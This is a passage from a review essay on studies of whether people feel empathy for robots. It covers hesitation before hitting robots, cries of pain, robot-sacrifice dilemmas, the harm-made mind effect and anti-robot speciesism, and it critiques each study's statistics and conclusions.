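The standing objection to hesitation times is that confusion or worry about cost could also make people hesitate. Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, tested this by interviewing people. Their participants spent about ten minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall, which acted out vacuuming and helped them make a shopping list. The experimenter then handed them a metal mallet and asked them to hit Pepper hard on the head once. Anyone who stood up to do it was stopped before striking the robot, and an interview followed.

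Only three of the 65 people in the analysis refused. The rest gave very mixed reasons for their delay:

- 30 were still taking in the instruction
- 25 were worried about the cost, although the experimenter had told them that the robot would break in a way that was easy to repair
- 18 were distracted by the mallet, which was heavier than some had expected
- 13 wondered whether Pepper would react, for instance by screaming or hitting back
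- 7 were working out how to do the most damage

Some participants also expressed concern for the robot. Sixteen people reported some kind of connection with Pepper, and several compared hitting it to hitting a child or a puppy. One worried that it could "probably feel pain". People aren't always right about why they paused, and some may have been embarrassed to admit to pity. But the length of a pause alone can't distinguish sympathy from planning the best way to hit the robot.

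Cost was presumably less of a worry with a Hexbug than with a Pepper, since Darling and colleagues gave every participant one as thanks for taking part. They also used trait empathy to answer the objection about cost. After the experiment, participants completed three parts of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a standard questionnaire. Those who scored high on empathic concern, the tendency to feel compassion for others, had hesitated for 6.39 seconds, compared with 3.55 seconds for low scorers (p < .005). If people paused only because the toy looked valuable, compassionate people would have no reason to pause longer.

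I don't think that quite follows, since compassionate people might also be more considerate of whoever owns the toy.

 

The results for still robots are better evidence on this question. People with more empathic concern tended to hesitate longer over these robots if they had read a story (a correlation of 0.37) but not if they hadn't (−0.12), and the difference was significant (p < .044). Respect for other people's property wouldn't explain this difference, because it should have slowed people down with or without a story. But the analysis covers only about 50 people, in the conditions where the story had already made the most difference, so it needs repeating on a new sample.

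Darling and colleagues write that empathy is at least "implicated" in the hesitation, which seems fair. But they also suggest that people hesitated because they felt empathy for the robot, and that stories produce this empathy, which is more than the data support. *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications*, a later review, leaves out the hedge "implicated" and says that empathic concern for robots "leads to more hesitation". The questionnaire measures compassion in general, not for robots, and a correlation doesn't show that compassion caused the delay.

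The findings on trait empathy also seem to conflict. In Rosenthal-von der Pütten's Pleo study, reactions to the torture video correlated with scores on the fantasy subscale, which measures how readily people identify with fictional characters. In the Hexbug study, fantasy scores had no significant effect. Darling and colleagues suggest that people may draw on a different kind of empathy when the robot is physically present. This is plausible, since a video of a robot is much like a film. But people with high fantasy scores also hesitated somewhat longer over the Hexbug (5.59 seconds versus 4.33), and one study can easily find a significant effect and another not, just by chance. Riek's film-clip study doesn't resolve the conflict, because its finding that people felt sorrier for more human-looking robots is about differences between robots, not between more and less empathic people.

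### Cries of pain

Giving people a choice that has a downside avoids some of the problems with timing them. Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* describes experiments by Marieke Wieringa, a doctoral researcher there, in which participants had to shake a robot violently. The robot either did nothing or made pitiful sounds and showed other signs of pain. People were less willing to shake it again if it had seemed to suffer.

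In one experiment, participants could shorten a boring task by shaking a robot for longer. Most had no problem shaking it when it was silent, but when it made pitiful sounds, they chose the boring task. The university reports no sample sizes or averages, so the size of the effect is unclear.

The choice shows that people would give something up to avoid shaking the robot, which a few seconds' delay does not. It also separates the effect of the robot's behaviour from that of its form, as comparing a silent linen cart with one that cries out would. It doesn't establish that people acted for the robot's sake. They may have wanted to avoid the unpleasant sound of whimpering, just as people go to some trouble to stop a car alarm. Testing a robot that made an equally irritating noise with no hint of pain would help to separate the two explanations.

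### Does the body matter?

*This robot stinks! Differences between perceived mistreatment of robot and computer partners* (Carlson, Lemmon and colleagues, 2017) came closer to testing humanlike form in person, though its participants watched the mistreatment instead of carrying it out. Groups of three or four people, plus an actor posing as one of them, decided what to save from a shipwreck. The actor then read their answers to either a Nao robot or a computer showing a similar face. The machine always got two answers wrong. The actor stayed neutral with half of the groups and insulted the machine with the others, saying for example that "this robot is stupid", but he never touched it.

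Of the 80 participants, those who saw him insult the robot reported more mistreatment and more sympathy than those who saw him insult the computer. Participants also credited the robot with more emotion when he insulted it than when he treated it neutrally. When he was neutral, sympathy for the robot and the computer did not differ significantly. This resembles the result for Atlas and Spot, where people favoured the humanlike robot only after seeing someone harm it.

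Giving both machines a similar face was a sensible way to isolate the effect of having a body, but when the Nao apologized for a mistake, it also hid its face in its arm as if wiping away tears, which the computer could not do. The voices also differed, and participants were much less familiar with robots than with computers. Participants watched in small groups and may have influenced one another, so their 80 answers are weaker evidence than 80 answers from people tested alone. The study supports the idea that a humanlike robot draws more sympathy than a computer with a face, but not the idea that the robot's shape is the reason.

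Another experiment, *Our Robots, Our Team* (2020), compared humanlike robots with mechanical-looking ones while participants gave noise blasts to humans and robots. Participants rated the humanlike robots as feeling slightly more pain than the humans, and the mechanical ones as feeling slightly less. Among members of the participants' own team, the average ratings were 3.81 for humanlike robots and 3.40 for the humans alongside them, compared with 3.50 for mechanical robots and 3.71 for the humans alongside those. The p-value for this pattern was .032, which is fairly weak evidence because the analysis tested eight hypotheses on each of three measures. Still, the result suggests that a robot's design can affect the feelings people ascribe to it when they are the ones harming it.

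The more recent experiments by Yang and colleagues also varied the robot's form, but they used videos, so they can't show whether people would hesitate longer with a humanoid in front of them. Bartneck and Hu expected that they would, reasoning that people mind killing a horse more than killing a mouse. They couldn't afford to test this because their method destroyed a robot with every participant, and a very humanlike android of the time, the Geminoid HI-1, cost about 200,000 euros. Riddoch and Cross also stopped people before they could hit Pepper because of the cost.

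## Judging robots that are described or pictured

When a robot is only described or pictured, researchers don't have to replace it after the experiment. They can therefore test designs that would have been too expensive for Bartneck and Hu to smash, and can change one detail of a robot while keeping the rest the same. The drawback is that they rely on what people say about an imagined case, where the answers have no consequences.

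### Sacrificing a robot to save people

Soldiers have held funerals for robots that cleared mines. According to Radboud University's *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), behavioural scientist Sari Nijssen wanted to know how far such feelings go. In *Saving the Robot or the Human?* (2019), she and her colleagues asked people whether they would sacrifice one individual to save a group of injured humans.

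The NESS's *Caring About Robots* (2019) describes the first of two experiments, in which the individual was a human, a human-looking robot or a machine-like one. Participants also read either a neutral story about the robot or one that gave it human attributes. Because looks and story vary independently, this design can separate their effects. It also includes a neutral story for comparison, which the Hexbug experiment lacked.

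People sacrificed robots more readily than humans, but they were less willing to sacrifice the human-looking robot than the mechanical one, or a robot with a humanizing story than one with a neutral story. *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019), an announcement from LMU, the Munich university of one of Nijssen's co-authors, adds that "many" participants would let the injured humans come to harm to spare a robot with emotional qualities. Neither university gives sample sizes or the share of people who sacrificed each victim, so "many" could be a modest minority, and it is unclear whether looks or story had the larger effect.

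The second experiment used two versions of the humanizing story, one that gave the robot agency and one that gave it feelings. Feelings did more to protect the robot. The Outline mentions hunger as one of the feelings that had this effect. The result fits the link that Gray and colleagues found between experience and judgments about harm. In IO+'s *A ‘sweet’ robot?*, a later interview about her doctoral work, Nijssen likewise gave more weight to a robot's behaviour and emotions than to whether it looks human.

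The NESS concludes that people would rather spare a cute robot with sad eyes than a mechanical one with obvious agency. That doesn't follow, because participants read that the robot had feelings and didn't watch it display any. People who watch a robot display feelings have to decide whether it has them, while a story can state that the robot suffers. Someone who accepts the story and spares the robot has shown that they care about suffering in a machine, but not that they would believe a real machine was suffering.

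Some people who refuse to sacrifice a robot may dislike doing harm themselves, without thinking that the robot is worth more than several humans. In the classic trolley dilemmas, most people would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but far fewer would push someone into its path, although the death toll is the same. This reluctance should be the same whichever story people read, so it shouldn't affect the comparison between stories. But the humanizing story also turned the robot into a character, while the injured people stayed anonymous. An experiment that gave the injured people a history too would show how much that mattered.

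Mamak (2021), in *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, worries about such choices on the road, where a driver has seconds to decide whom to hit. Existing law puts human life first, so a driver who hesitated to sacrifice a robot might commit a crime. Mamak suggests that manufacturers may have to mark robots so that people can tell them from humans in an emergency. Nijssen's results are a poor guide to that situation because the driver knows nothing about the robot's feelings or past and can judge it only by its looks. Looks might therefore matter far more on the road than they did in Nijssen's results.

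### The harm-made mind

In Nijssen's second experiment, people were more reluctant to harm a robot when the story gave it feelings. People can also credit a thing with feelings because someone has wronged it. *The Harm-Made Mind* (Ward, Olsen and Wegner, 2013) reports four experiments on intentional harm to a patient in a vegetative state, a robot or a corpse. People attributed more mind to these victims than to the same entities unharmed. Ward's explanation, quoted in LiveScience's *Don't Hurt That Robot! How Morality Muddles Perception of a Mind*, is that people sense a wrong, "so someone must be there to receive that wrong".

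The theory behind this, moral typecasting, holds that people see a moral act as having two roles, an agent who does it and a patient it is done to. If only one role is filled, people tend to fill the other. For example, a visitor who sees a porter deliberately torment a hospital's linen cart has a wrongdoer but no victim, and so tends to suppose that the cart can suffer. Ward's stories had obvious wrongdoers. LiveScience lists a corrupt nurse who starved the patient, a caretaker who stabbed the robot and a mortician who violated the corpse.

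In a fifth experiment, Ward and colleagues found the reverse for a conscious human. People who read that a woman called Sharon was physically abused by her boss thought her less aware and less able to feel pain than did people who read about Sharon and her boss without the abuse. Ward and colleagues link this to dehumanization, the tendency to deny victims their full humanity. Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, suggest that the rating scale may have contributed to the pattern. Ratings of a corpse or a robot start near the bottom, with little room to fall, and ratings of Sharon start near the top, with little room to rise. That can't explain why the ratings moved at all, but it may have hidden any movement in the opposite direction.

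Later experiments have mostly confirmed that harm makes robots seem more capable of feeling. Swiderska and Küster (2018) used pictures instead of stories and found that people attributed more mind to wounded faces, including faces altered to look robotic. Marieke Wieringa and colleagues replicated the effect with written stories in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (2024), where participants thought a harmed robot more capable of pain than an unharmed one. The effect was no stronger when the robot could detect and simulate emotions. In Wieringa's shaking experiments, by contrast, a robot's pitiful sounds changed what people chose to do, perhaps because they heard the robot whimper instead of reading about its abilities.

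The same paper also explains why the effect might be hard to find. Harm made the robot seem more capable of pain, and people who thought it more capable of pain also attributed more mind to it overall. But among people who rated the robot equally capable of pain, those who had read about harm attributed less mind to it. These opposing tendencies could roughly cancel out in a rating of overall mind, which might be why Küster and colleagues found no overall effect of harm on attributed mind in their videos of Atlas and Spot.

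### A burn, a taser and a flower

For *Seeing the mind of robots*, Küster and Swiderska showed each of 253 people one computer-generated picture of a human or robotic avatar, with or without a burn on one side of its face. In the picture, a hand either pointed a taser at the avatar or offered it a flower. Both avatars had the same neutral expression, so neither looked more distressed. Participants rated the avatar's mind, mainly its capacity to feel, on a scale from 1 to 7.

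A burn raised these ratings, but whether the face was human or robotic mattered far more. Küster and Swiderska report partial eta squared, a measure of how much of the variation in ratings one factor accounts for, leaving aside what the other factors explain. It was 0.37 for the type of avatar and 0.03 for the burn. Averaging over the taser and flower pictures gives these ratings of mind:

| Avatar | Unharmed | Burned |
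|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.12 | 4.90 |
| Robotic | 2.13 | 2.35 |

Küster and Swiderska conclude that they replicated the harm-made mind effect for both avatars, but the robot's ratings are weak support for that. The burn raised the robot's rating by about a fifth of a point and the human's by more than three-quarters of a point. Ward's experiments suggest that the robot's rating should rise and the human's should fall. The difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance (p = .139), so the study doesn't refute Ward, but most of the overall effect came from the human face.

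The intention behind the hand's action made no reliable difference to how much mind people attributed to the avatar. This is consistent with moral typecasting, since kind and cruel acts both need a recipient. But every picture included a hand, so the study can't show whether seeing someone act on the robot leads people to attribute a mind to it. A picture of the avatar alone would have tested that.

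Intention did affect judgments of right and wrong, but less when the gesture was directed at a robot. On a scale where 1 means "definitely wrong", people rated pointing the taser at the human 2.29 and pointing it at the robot 3.63, not far below the neutral midpoint of 4. They rated offering a flower to the human 5.07 and offering one to the robot 4.35.

The more humanlike avatar was a picture of a human, and people presumably judged it as one. These numbers therefore compare a human with a robot, and they can't show whether a robot with a more human face would draw more concern than one with a less human face.

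### Varying eleven features at once

Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, compared artificial beings with one another using a conjoint experiment, a method from market research in which people repeatedly choose between two products whose features vary at random. In this study, the 1,163 American participants were shown artificial beings instead of products and chose which of the two it would be more morally wrong to harm.

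The researchers varied 11 features. A being's body could be humanlike, robot-like or absent, and its purpose could be, for example, companionship or work for a business. Most of the other features, such as cooperation and emotion expression, were set to "not at all", "somewhat" or "to a great extent". Each person made 13 choices and saw the same seven of the 11 features each time.

Ladak and colleagues randomly drew the level of each feature separately, so beings with humanlike bodies were no more likely than the others to express emotions or cooperate. Over some 30,000 descriptions, these other features averaged out. Any remaining difference in how often people chose humanlike beings must therefore come from the words "human-like physical body".

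All 11 features had an effect. For each feature, the table shows how much the chance that people would choose a being as the more wrong to harm changed between the lowest level and the highest.

| Feature | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognizes emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Humanlike body (against no body) | 15.9 |
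| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Uses human language | 11.3 |
| Autonomy | 10.6 |
| Complexity | 9.1 |

The paper's abstract lists a humanlike body among the largest effects, but the 15.9-point figure compares it with no body at all. A robot-like body adds 6.6 points, so giving a robot a human shape instead of a robotic one adds 9.3, less than half of what expressing emotions adds. The 9.3-point difference is the more relevant figure for a question about humanlike robots. As in Nijssen's results, form matters but emotion matters more.

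The evidence is more mixed for Nijssen's view that feelings matter more than agency. Consistent with that view, autonomy counted for less than half as much as emotion expression. But acting on moral judgments counted most, and in Gray and colleagues' survey morality belonged with agency, not experience. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AI as a threat and so give it moral concern only if it means well. That is plausible, though they didn't measure how threatened anyone felt.

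The design separates the features participants read about, but it doesn't control what they inferred from them. Someone who reads "human-like physical body" may imagine a creature that can feel pain. Ladak and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the effect of the body, because the descriptions already included features that suggest a mind. But each person saw only seven features, so about 40% of those who read about a body read nothing about emotion expression and could make their own assumptions about it.

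The percentages also rank the features without measuring how much concern people have. A participant who thinks it fine to harm any machine still had to pick one of the two, and may have picked the more humanlike one only because they had to answer. Shape may matter less when participants aren't comparing robots side by side. *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies* (2025) analysed 1,395 stories in which 465 people imagined humans treating robots well or badly. It reports that signs of moral patiency appeared about equally often for humanlike, animal-like and machine-like robots. However, asking for a story about moral treatment may itself lead people to write about the robot as something that can be wronged.

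### Robots that pass for people

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Anti-Robot Speciesism* that a robot would get less moral concern than a person even if nobody could tell the two apart. They borrow the term "speciesism" from debates about animals, where it means giving beings different moral worth because of their species.

In one of the six studies, 301 people rated how much a pharmacy employee seemed to have consciousness and a soul, on a scale from 0 to 10. Two groups saw the same photograph of a woman, but one read that she was human and the other that she was an advanced robot. A third group saw Erica, an existing humanlike robot. The woman's average rating was 8.60 when she was described as human and 1.68 when she was described as a robot, while Erica's was 0.90. Since the photograph of the woman was the same, the word "robot" alone accounts for the gap of nearly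 seven points between her two ratings.

De Freitas and colleagues regard this as a bias, because people deny such robots humanlike capacities even when nothing distinguishes them from humans. In another study, people who thought of the robot as less of a living organism also credited it with less consciousness, soul and empathy. But the description in that study defined "indistinguishable" as looking and moving like a human, passing for one in long conversations and doing the same work. A participant could consistently accept all of that and still doubt that the robot is conscious. Calling this doubt a bias assumes an answer to the philosophical question of whether such a robot would be conscious, which the experiment doesn't address.

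These findings don't really conflict with the conjoint experiment, because Ladak and colleagues compared artificial beings only with one another, whereas the speciesism studies mainly compared robots with humans. When De Freitas and colleagues compared two robots, people attributed slightly more consciousness and soul to the more humanlike one than to the other, Erica, and felt more comfortable about shopping where it worked (5.35 against 3.92). So a human appearance can lead people to attribute a little more mind to a robot, but still far less than they attribute to an actual human. Similarly, in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, adults who judged a humanoid robot alongside a human boy overwhelmingly denied the robot moral standing and mental life, although younger children tended to grant it both.

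Only the last of the six speciesism studies directly measured moral concern, which is different from comfort in a shop. In it, 519 people imagined robots indistinguishable from humans and watched a video of one introducing itself. One group learned nothing more. A second read that the robots die as their parts wear out, and a third read that people send the robots into radioactive mines, where the damage kills them early. Participants then rated statements, including that avoidable harm to the robot would be wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, concern averaged 51.14 in the first group, 49.49 in the second and 35.32 in the third.

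People told about the mines also thought the robots less able to understand that they were being harmed (40.05, against 47.21 in the first group). De Freitas and colleagues believe that people play down this ability so that they can feel better about exploiting the robots, much as meat eaters play down the minds of the animals they eat. But in their analysis, lower ratings of the robots' understanding account for only about 4 of the nearly 16 points by which concern fell. Much of the rest may come from the simpler thought that if somebody has to die in a radioactive mine, it should be a robot rather than a human. The story said that the mines were too hazardous for humans, and one of the statements was about whether it would be wrong to let the robot die.

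The mining results also seem to reverse the harm-made mind effect, since harm was associated with less perceived mind. One possible explanation is that the mining robots had no obvious villain like the caretaker who stabbed Ward's robot, only employers whose reasons most participants could probably accept. Another is that the robots were supposed to be mentally like humans, which may put them closer to Sharon than to a machine. Researchers would need to put a plainly mechanical robot in the same mine to separate these explanations, and none of the six studies did.
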